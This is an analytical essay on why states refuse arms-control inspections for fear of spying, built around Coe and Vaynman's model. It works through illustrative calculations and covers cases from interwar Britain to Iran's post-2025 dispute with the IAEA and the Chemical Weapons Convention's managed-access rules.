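W_n is what B could expect from a conflict once it was armed, and V_c is what B would get with no deal. The 1 stands for the current period, for which B has already accepted a division. The left-hand side adds what A could gain by attacking a host that is open to inspection to what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and then arming. If the sum exceeds the value of the whole dispute, no division can satisfy both sides, and one of them will break the deal.

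W_o grows as inspections reveal more, so there is a highest detection rate that still meets this condition. That is the ceiling, τ_max. When A's own intelligence falls short of the floor, a deal exists only if:

τ_min ≤ τ_max

An inspection of state B must reveal enough to reassure state A, but not so much that A would rather exploit the knowledge than keep its word. If no inspection can meet both conditions, A can promise not to exploit what it learns, but it cannot make that promise binding. B expects A to break the promise, so it refuses the inspection.

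If inspections reveal nothing of military use, W_o equals W_c and the ceiling disappears. B can admit as many inspectors as A wants without becoming easier to attack, so detection can rise until B no longer gains by cheating. An agreement spares both sides the expense of arming and the damage of conflict, so there is always a surplus to share. Detection does not have to be perfect, because B is better off with the deal than without it. Fear of cheating can therefore block an agreement only when something else prevents adequate inspections.

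When both states can arm and inspect, one very secretive state is enough to prevent a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for even one side.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the paper, whose model is more complicated. Suppose a host gains 3 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 2 if it is caught. With detection probability p, its expected gain from cheating is 3(1 − p) − 2p, or 3 − 5p. This falls to zero at p = 0.6, so the floor on detection probability is 0.6.

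Suppose also that leakage does the host 5p² of harm, where p is the share of cheating that inspections catch, so each further step of access exposes more than the last. If the agreement is worth 1.25 to the host, it will accept inspections only while 5p² is at most 1.25, which means p can be no higher than 0.5. (In Coe and Vaynman's model, this ceiling comes from the inspecting state's temptation to attack, which this example replaces with a simple measure of harm to the host.) Inspections that catch 60 percent of cheating would work, but the host will not accept more than 50 percent, so there is no deal.

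If better instruments halve the leakage to 2.5p², the ceiling rises to the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The two sides can then agree on any detection rate between 0.6 and 0.71. Other changes can also close the gap:

| Change | Detection needed from inspections | Most the host accepts | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| Leakage halved | 0.60 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Penalty raised from 2 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only just |
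| Satellites already catch 30% of cheating | 0.43 | 0.50 | Yes |

In the last row, inspectors need to catch only 43 percent of what the satellites miss to bring total detection up to 60 percent.

### Which weapons are hard to inspect safely?

The minimum monitoring needed is high when a host can arm quickly and when arming would greatly change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. A limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few secret bombs matter much more when the limit is zero.

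How much inspection a state will accept depends on which other secrets are kept near the sites inspectors must visit. A ban on producing nuclear material requires access to reactors and enrichment plants, which are large, few in number and slow to produce it. If a treaty allowed the material but banned making it into weapons, inspectors would have to visit many military bases, since the work is small in scale and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, since access there could have given the United States bombing targets.

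Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), look for the source of both limits in the technology. Nearly every technology has military and civilian uses, and they argue that this alone does not doom an agreement. They give more weight to how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration).

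Inspectors need more access when military equipment is hard to tell apart from civilian equipment. A warship looks quite different from a cargo ship, and converting one into the other takes time, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Granting access is riskier for the host when the equipment is closely tied to the rest of its industry or armed forces. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed models may also learn how the host builds its other drones, pick up trade secrets, and find out which factories could switch to military production in a war. A visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear plants tend to stand apart from the rest of a country's forces.

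| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970 | Intrusive inspections needed but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Satellites or restricted inspections: aircraft, warships | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. They rated 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. These ratings deserve some caution because Vaynman and Volpe were judging their own theory. They counted motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, but the data set has no record of states considering one, as it does for drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also left out components such as microprocessors. They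 expect most of the technologies they excluded would fall into the dead zone, but think states have little to gain from limiting them.

Technologies that moved from one category to another are better evidence. In the 1960s American analysts could tell Soviet scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no verification rules. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and satellites came to serve purposes ranging from missile targeting to shipping. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Other scholars blame these failures on the collapse in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks had already stalled over problems such as whether to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

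The method of inspection also matters, and *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* points out that the 2019 model leaves it out. Sensors outside the host's borders can avoid the trade-off altogether. For instance, the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty detects explosions through the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles, without sending anyone into a suspect site. But new technology can also help a host hide things, which makes intrusive inspections more necessary.

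### Is refusal a sign of guilt?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host has a reason to refuse inspection whether or not it has anything to hide. Their appendix says that a host's decision to stay closed when there is no deal "has nothing to do with" concealing its arming. Its rival already knows that it is arming, and the host stays closed only to avoid giving the rival an advantage in a conflict. American officials, by contrast, took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

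This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the model a host without a deal always arms, so no innocent host ever refuses inspection. Iraq after 1996 seems to have been an innocent host that did refuse, so a realistic estimate has to allow for refusals by both innocent hosts and hosts that are arming.

Suppose that 30 of 100 suspected hosts are cheating, and that 90 percent of the cheaters and 70 percent of the honest hosts refuse inspection. (These figures are also invented.) Then 27 cheaters and 49 honest hosts refuse, so about 36 percent of the states that refuse are cheating. An observer who already put the chance of cheating at 30 percent learns very little from a refusal. Acceptance is more informative, because only 3 of the 24 states that accept, or 12.5 percent, are cheating.

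The probability that a refusing host is cheating depends on how much the inspection would leak. If it leaked so little that only 10 percent of honest hosts refused, there would be 7 honest refusals alongside the 27 guilty ones, and the probability of cheating would rise to 79 percent. Reducing leakage is useful even if the host still refuses, because it makes an innocent explanation less likely. A government that wants to discredit a rival can instead demand an inspection so intrusive that almost any state would refuse it.

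### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent host. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. The worked example suggests that even a modest rate can matter when the range for agreement is narrow. Suppose one inspection in ten finds an honest host guilty, and the host suffers the penalty of 2. An honest host then loses 0.2 on average, which makes cheating relatively more attractive and raises the floor to 0.64. The agreement is also worth 0.2 less, so the ceiling falls to about 0.65 even with the leakage halved. At a false alarm rate of 15 percent, no deal is possible. Harsher penalties can lower the floor, but they also increase the harm from each false alarm.

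Coe and Vaynman state that without the trade-off, a deal is possible even if the host could arm quickly and the inspecting state could respond only slowly. But their proof relies on each period being short enough that a single secret attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a host could finish a decisive weapon before anyone could react, even certain detection might come too late to deter it.

The model probably also understates the risk of letting inspectors in even once. In the model, A's prospects in a conflict drop back to W_c if B shuts inspectors out again, even though A would still know what they had seen.

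Finally, the model assumes that both players know every value in the game and that the only secret is whether B has tried to arm. A real host has to guess how much its rival would gain from exploiting an inspection, and the rival has to guess how much the host fears this. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, American officials were largely unaware of how dangerous the inspections looked to Saddam Hussein, so one of their main cases does not fit the assumption. That lack of awareness may even have made the dispute worse, because a government that doesn't know how much access the other side will accept may keep asking for more than it will ever get.

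### When the inspecting state cannot use its evidence

The signal of cheating in the model is public, so A can act on it at once. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) explains why real governments often keep such evidence secret. Proof of a violation may come from a spy, an intercepted call or a satellite, and publishing it can show the target how to avoid being caught again. Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders had a chance to order the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

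A 2018 draft of *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how the United States found clear signs in 1978 that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help organise an international response, but they withheld the information.

Detecting violations does little to deter more of them if nobody dares to reveal what was found. In the worked example, suppose the inspecting state would act on only four out of five detections. It would then need to detect 75 percent of cheating to have the same effect as detecting 60 percent and always acting, but the host's ceiling is 71 percent even after the leakage has been halved. Evidence from agreed inspections largely avoids this problem because the host already knows how the inspectors got it, which gives inspections an advantage over spying even where spying alone would detect enough.

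Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can keep secrets. Governments give it evidence in confidence, and it checks the evidence and publishes only its conclusions. They find that almost half of international organisations have some such procedure. But the organisation needs a reputation for good security, and governments can still steer it towards their rivals by choosing which secrets to share. To protect the host, Coe and Vaynman propose a similar third party that inspects everything and reports only whether the host complied. Both states would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it, which is hard to believe after UNSCOM.

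A state can have reason to keep quiet about a violation even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by it.

### Can uncertainty make a deal easier?

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman keeps the trade-off from the earlier article but no longer assumes that states are sure of each other's incentives. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that their timing depends on political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or mass protests, which makes rivals less certain about what that country wants.

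A state that is 90 percent sure its rival has strong reasons to cheat will not sign an agreement. If a new leader takes over and that estimate falls to 50 percent, an agreement with intensive monitoring becomes a reasonable risk. Vaynman calls this path risking. States that used to trust each other respond to new doubts by hedging, which means putting an informal understanding into writing and adding light reporting.

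The book therefore amends the 2019 argument without overturning it. Doubt about a rival's intentions can lead hostile states to negotiate, but they then require intrusive monitoring, which is the kind most likely to exceed what the host will accept. The same doubt might also make the host willing to accept more, because a host that is no longer sure its rival plans to attack has less to fear from what the rival's inspectors see.

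The two works also differ on why the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty giving up their intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman emphasise a switch to less revealing inspections, while the book emphasises each government's uncertainty about political changes in the other. Both may be right, since uncertainty could have made the talks worth pursuing and less revealing inspections could have made the treaty safe enough to sign.

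## When have states refused inspections for fear of spying?

Very different governments have refused inspections because, they said, the inspectors would spy. They include a democracy with half-empty arsenals, a closed dictatorship, the world's strongest military power and a state under bombardment. Espionage is also a convenient excuse for a government that plans to cheat, since it will not admit its real reason for keeping inspectors out.

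A state's claim that it refused inspections for fear of spying is more believable if its officials gave the same reason in private, and if it was willing to accept an inspection that revealed less. The claim is less believable if the state later turned out to be cheating, though a cheating state may also fear spying. Iraq, for example, was hiding a biological weapons programme in the early 1990s, and it also had spies among its inspectors.

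### Britain between the world wars

From 1921 the great powers held conferences on limiting their armed forces. France would accept limits on armies and air forces only if inspectors could check them, because it feared Germany would rearm. Spies and newspapers would not reveal enough, because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained soldiers and mechanics at short notice.

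Inspections probably would have worked. The Treaty of Versailles had put Germany under intrusive Allied supervision, and Coe and Vaynman found in British Cabinet papers that both Britain and France thought it had been effective. Britain nevertheless resisted inspections of its own forces. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the Cabinet that inspectors might discover how little war material Britain had in stock. Some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

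The Cabinet was especially worried about what France would see. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and other alliances depended on that promise. French inspectors who saw the depots might conclude that it was worthless. American officials thought they would give away more information through inspection visits than they gained, and feared that Japan, a rival, would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

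The powers limited large warships by size, total tonnage and gun calibre without any inspectors. The Admiralty told the Cabinet that nobody could hide the number of ships or the size of their guns. Only a small excess in tonnage might escape notice. Britain's resistance to inspection helped defeat the wider disarmament proposals.

Britain's fear looks genuine. Ministers discussed it in secret and could hardly have announced it without revealing the shortage. Britain also accepted limits that needed no inspection. The Admiralty had its own reasons to dislike disarmament, but an armed service would not normally invent a story about its own weakness.

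### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The flights were meant to make a surprise attack harder to prepare, and they might well have revealed large troop movements. But the proposal did not limit any weapons, so there was no cheating to detect. The Soviet government rejected the proposal, saying the flights would be used for spying.

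In a 1951 estimate, since declassified and quoted by Coe and Vaynman, CIA analysts expected mutual inspection to give each side collateral information about the other's economy, weapons, training and maintenance. They thought the United States would gain more of it because Soviet society was so closed. They made an exception for atomic research, because the Soviet Union knew little about the American programme and would "gain heavily". The Soviet complaint therefore had some basis, since the two sides would have learned different amounts from the same access.

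Less is known about what Soviet leaders said in private, because few records of their discussions are available. The Soviet Union did accept on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, when it signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. That year it also proposed at the UN that states disarm in stages, with more inspection as more weapons disappeared. Its diplomats argued that inspectors who arrived before disarmament was complete could use what they saw against the host's security.

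No agreement replaced Open Skies at the time. The United States began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory in 1956 and later used satellites, so it took many of the photographs Open Skies would have allowed, but without permission. A multinational treaty on observation flights followed in 1992. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes information from those flights as critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Agreed flights can evidently produce useful intelligence, which is what the Soviet government had objected to in 1955.

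### Three inspections or seven?

The two governments came closer to agreeing to ban nuclear tests. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Soviet negotiators had earlier accepted such visits only if they were voluntary. They said compulsory visits would be used to collect information unrelated to the ban, "in short, espionage".

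By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that five are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits would have a 55 percent chance. The extra visits would roughly double the chance of detection but more than double the number of trips a spy could join. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites first. Each government had based its number of visits on a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept and, as Daley points out, neither got the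 number from a seismologist.

American officials privately took the Soviet fear seriously. In a top-secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, analysts wrote that the main Soviet concern was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and make it easier for the United States to destroy Soviet nuclear forces in a first strike. The analysts also thought that Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they did not control. Egel and Vaynman add that Soviet leaders feared openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the Soviet system.

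The paper records what Americans believed, which may not be what Soviet leaders thought. But the Americans had little reason to make excuses for the Soviet Union in a secret document, and they could have dismissed the espionage complaint as propaganda.

The treaty signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where verification would have required inspectors. The Soviet Union cheated on other agreements by building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk and by running an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the ban on such weapons. That record makes the American demand for more inspections look reasonable, but it does not show that the Soviet fear of spies was false in 1963.

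### The American retreat of 1987

For most of the Cold War, the United States could demand intrusive inspections without thinking much about its own secrets because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, to claim the moral high ground.

In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. A senior American official later admitted that the inspections were no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Officials had noted that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal the design of American warheads and the devices meant to get them past missile defences. The two governments agreed on limits only in 1972, after satellites had made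 it possible to count missile silos and submarines.

The same problem divided the American government in 1984, when it was drafting a treaty on chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the Soviet Union could then get into secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by filing a complaint. According to a declassified CIA memorandum, they also opposed making proposals that the United States could not accept itself.

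In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Satellites could not reliably count the missiles because their launchers could move at night, and broad access to factories and bases would have made cheating much harder. Soviet negotiators refused because they thought inspectors would use the visits to study the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

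The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In August 1986, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed inspections of Soviet forces in Europe. Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspections had mostly been "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

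Coe and Vaynman interpret this as fear for the careers of military leaders more than fear of an American attack. If they are right, the public complaint about espionage was partly a pretext, probably to hide the forces' poor condition more than banned weapons. Inspections would even have helped Gorbachev by letting him learn more about what his own armed forces and arms factories were doing.

In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive inspections to George Shultz, the American secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, the lead Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors to stop at the factory gates, while the Soviet Union would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior arms control adviser, show that Soviet officials were seriously considering inspections.

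American officials now had to consider that their demand for inspections would also let Soviet inspectors into American factories. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviet Union could have inspected the plant where Kellogg's made its breakfast cereal. The more serious worry was that inspectors would learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether.

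Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that the closer a government tries to get to complete certainty, the more it puts its own unrelated secrets at risk. In November 1987, less than a month before the treaty was complete, the two sides were still arguing over American sites that Washington wanted to keep closed. They settled on more limited inspections, with permanent monitoring at one production facility on each side.

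By most of the tests for pretext, the American fear appears genuine. Officials expressed it in internal debates and in public, they accepted a less revealing inspection, and the secrets they wanted to protect lay outside the treaty. The original American demand, however, had been partly insincere. For years the United States had treated Soviet refusal as a sign of bad faith, yet it would not accept the same terms itself.

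### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. By 1991 American officials knew about the enormous Soviet programme and were not sure it had ended, but the United States still opposed stronger monitoring. In a history of the Soviet programme that Coe and Vaynman quote, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude that the United States gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories "primarily to protect its own biodefense program".

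Other governments kept negotiating, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol that required states to declare relevant facilities and allowed visits and investigations. In July the American delegate, Donald Mahley, announced the United States would not support it. He argued the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

If the first objection was right, inspections under the protocol would not have worked. As Daley notes, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. An inspector could therefore learn a lot about a company without finding out whether it had broken the ban. But declarations and visits would have made it riskier to use a known facility for weapons work, even if they could not find a hidden laboratory.

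The talks also failed for reasons other than espionage. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The confidentiality dispute was partly about protecting companies, since a drug firm could lose a valuable process to a foreign competitor without any harm to national security.

In September 2001, American newspapers revealed that the United States had run secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment. The government said the work was defensive and legal, while critics thought that building the bomb might have violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The projects show that the United States had real secrets to protect, but they also make its refusal of inspections look more suspicious, because inspectors might have asked whether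 some of the work was legal.

The United States suggested national laws and other voluntary steps rather than a less revealing protocol, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiators' mandate. The convention still has no standing system of verification. This refusal is harder to defend than the earlier American one, because in 1987 the United States at least accepted a narrower inspection.

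### Iran since June 2025

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began long before the June 2025 bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, 2025, the day before Israel attacked.

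The agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran's parliament voted 221 to 0 to suspend cooperation, and the law took effect on July 2. Iran International, a London-based news channel critical of the Iranian government, reported that legislators accused the agency of supplying intelligence that had helped the attackers. One senior legislator, Mahmoud Nabavian, claimed that guards had found microchips in inspectors' shoes.

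Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025) reports a more specific accusation by Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, who said only the agency had known the location of the first site hit, a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor. In November 2026, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), Eslami called the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, "one of our enemies" and accused him of passing on information. The agency did not immediately respond.

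These accusations are much weaker than the ones about Iraq, which American officials eventually confirmed in part. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows that inspectors visited the fuel-plate plant on June 9, four days before the attack. The timing is consistent with Eslami's suspicion, but also with an ordinary inspection. Foreign intelligence services had been watching Iran's nuclear programme for decades, so it is hard to believe that only the agency knew about the plant.

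On June 12 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled because of the attack. Five months later the agency still did not know the plant's precise location, so it could hardly have given that location to Israel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's lawful reports are a more plausible source of useful information. They state how much uranium Iran has enriched and to what level, and describe the equipment running at each enrichment plant. The agency sends them to its board of 35 countries, which includes the United States. As in Iraq, an attacker could learn something from inspections without recruiting an inspector.

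#### Where access stands

Iran has allowed some inspections and refused others. In September 2025 it signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them, with procedures that took its concerns into account. The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that by early 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction. But Iran kept them out of all the bombed sites and publicly declared the Cairo agreement void. In a letter dated February 2, it called normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of threats and attacks.

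The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, and the fighting hit more nuclear facilities. In June the agency said an interim agreement between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Iran insisted its key sites would stay closed until a final agreement. In August, Eslami said inspectors could not visit damaged sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved, as Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports.

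The sites were still closed in late November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

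#### The missing uranium

The most important unanswered question concerns Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg on the day of the first attack, and has been unable to verify the material since. An inspection would probably work, because inspectors could weigh and measure the uranium if Iran showed it to them.

Iran would have to reveal where the uranium is, which is also what an attacker would most like to know. In 1987 the United States could prove that it had given up its missiles while protecting its stealth technology, but Iran cannot so easily provide proof and keep its secret. On the day of the first attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. IMNA's *Iran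 Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information* reports that Iran later protested when Grossi spoke publicly about where the material was, calling it a breach of confidentiality.

The danger to Iran is real, and its decision to open undamaged plants but not bombed ones fits a fear of further attacks. That fear does not explain the restrictions Iran imposed from 2021, four years before the bombing. Iran has also kept changing its conditions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*, Iran has demanded that the agency condemn the strikes. This looks more like bargaining, since a condemnation would not make any site safer to inspect.

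No internal Iranian records are available to show whether Iran is protecting the uranium from bombing, keeping it for a weapon, or withholding access to get a better agreement.

### Which refusals look like pretexts?

| Refusal | Do private records support the fear? | Did the state accept something less revealing? | Was it cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1932–33 | Yes | Yes, naval limits without inspectors | There were no general limits to break |
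| Soviet Union, 1955 | Few records available | Yes, but only in Antarctica | The proposal set no limits |
| Soviet Union, 1963 | American records do | It offered three visits a year | Not on underground tests, which stayed legal |
| United States, 1987 | Yes | Yes, limited missile inspections | No sign that it was hiding banned missiles |
| United States, 2001 | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Iran, since 2025 | No records available | Only at undamaged sites | In breach before the war; uranium still unverified |

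The best evidence that a state sincerely feared spying comes from Britain in the 1930s and the United States in 1987. These cases also have the most internal records, and democracies tend to open their archives sooner than dictatorships. The Soviet and Iranian refusals may look more suspicious partly because outsiders know less about them.

The cases do not show how often fear of spying blocks an agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose many of these documents to support their theory, and a government that refused inspections for a simpler reason would not appear in the table.

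### Who decides how much verification is enough?

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of nuclear verification, gives more weight to domestic politics. A government can estimate how likely its instruments are to detect a violation, but politicians decide what probability is good enough. Opponents of an agreement can set the standard so high that no inspection will meet it.

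Daley illustrates her argument with the test ban. A country can weaken the tremor that reaches foreign instruments by setting off an underground explosion inside a very large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. The cheating state would need to find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed, and keep radioactive gas from escaping. Opponents of a ban assumed all this would be easy and argued that any chance of evasion was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences for a state that was caught. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither could determine from the science how much risk to take.

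Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic quarrels over verification are hard to settle only because inspections can expose secrets. If they couldn't, the two governments could agree to enough monitoring to satisfy their most suspicious critics.

The reply works for critics who would support an agreement if the inspections were good enough, but those who oppose the agreement itself and use verification as an excuse can always point to another way to cheat that inspectors might miss. The espionage argument also does little to answer critics who think their country would win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that such people should still prefer to win it at lower cost, but that assumes the other state would agree to lose.

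Domestic politics also affects how much a state fears spying. Soviet agencies concluded in the mid-1980s that they had exaggerated the danger of inspections, and the Politburo overruled its top general. The Soviet leadership had changed its mind about which secrets were worth protecting, even though American spies were no less interested in Soviet missiles.

Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying can lead a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Testing the instruments together before either government has committed itself to a position can interrupt this cycle. Egel and Vaynman report that joint experiments led the United States and the Soviet Union to revise their views of what equipment for monitoring nuclear tests could do. Such experiments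 cannot determine how much risk a government should take, but they make it harder for opponents to exaggerate what the instruments would miss.

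## Which rules have limited what inspectors can learn?

Governments that admitted foreign inspectors to sensitive sites usually limited where the inspectors could go, which instruments they could carry and what they could take home. Most of these limits also made cheating easier to hide, so negotiators had to decide how much detection they would give up to protect each secret.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

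The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. A hostile government could demand to inspect an air base or a laboratory that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies had feared this in 1984, when their government was drafting a treaty.

The convention deals with this through *managed access*, or inspection under agreed limits. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the rules for these "challenge inspections". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons picks the team, keeps it as small as the job allows, and excludes citizens of the accusing state and the host. The accusing state may send an observer, who can talk to that state's embassy throughout. The team must tell the observer what it finds,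 but the observer sees only as much of the site as the host permits.

The accusing state draws a perimeter around the place it suspects. The line must run at least ten metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. A host that objects can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the original area. The host can therefore hold the inspectors further back for a while, but it cannot redraw the map to leave out a building. The clock starts when the team lands:

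| Hours after the team reaches the country | Latest point at which the host must act |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | (The host learns which site it is, at the latest) |
| 12 | Start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accept the perimeter or propose another |
| 36 | Bring the team to the perimeter |
| 108 | Let the team inside |

The 108 hours consist of 36 for the journey and 72 for negotiating the perimeter. Including the notice period, a host can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The host need not record departing vehicles for roughly the first day, and its own logs may be the only record of them for up to another day. Deadlines are shorter at sites the host has already declared as chemical facilities.

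Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. Someone could therefore easily carry out a notebook or a small vial, though a truckload of chemicals would be hard to remove. The inspectors can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. This partly makes up for the delay, since a hurried clean-up may leave traces.

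Inside the site, the host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's secret formula. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to inspect, and a set number of rooms within a sensitive building. In exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

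These protections also limit what inspectors can learn. If inspectors may enter a quarter of the buildings and a quarter of the rooms in each, a random choice gives them about a 6 percent chance of entering any particular room. Their chances would be better if they could use samples or traffic to decide where to look. The convention bans any toxic chemical made as a weapon, listed or not, but if analysis is limited to listed chemicals, inspectors may miss a new poison that the host has invented. The Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed in secret, were not on the lists until 2020.

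A host that withholds anything must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it withholds is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An air force that had draped a secret aircraft could uncover one wheel and a wingtip to show that the object was not a chemical reactor while revealing little about the aircraft.

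However, the inspectors cannot force the host to give them access. The host may take whatever measures it needs to protect national security. The convention forbids it to use that right to hide a violation, but nobody on the site can overrule it. The team can only report how much access it got and leave governments to draw their conclusions.

Inspectors may not seek or record facts that are clearly unrelated to the accusation, and they may not keep irrelevant material they collect by accident. The host sees a draft of the report and can ask the organisation not to share confidential material outside it, but the organisation decides whether to agree.

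No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021. Managed access helped make the right to demand one acceptable, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a determined cheat or an observer sent to spy.

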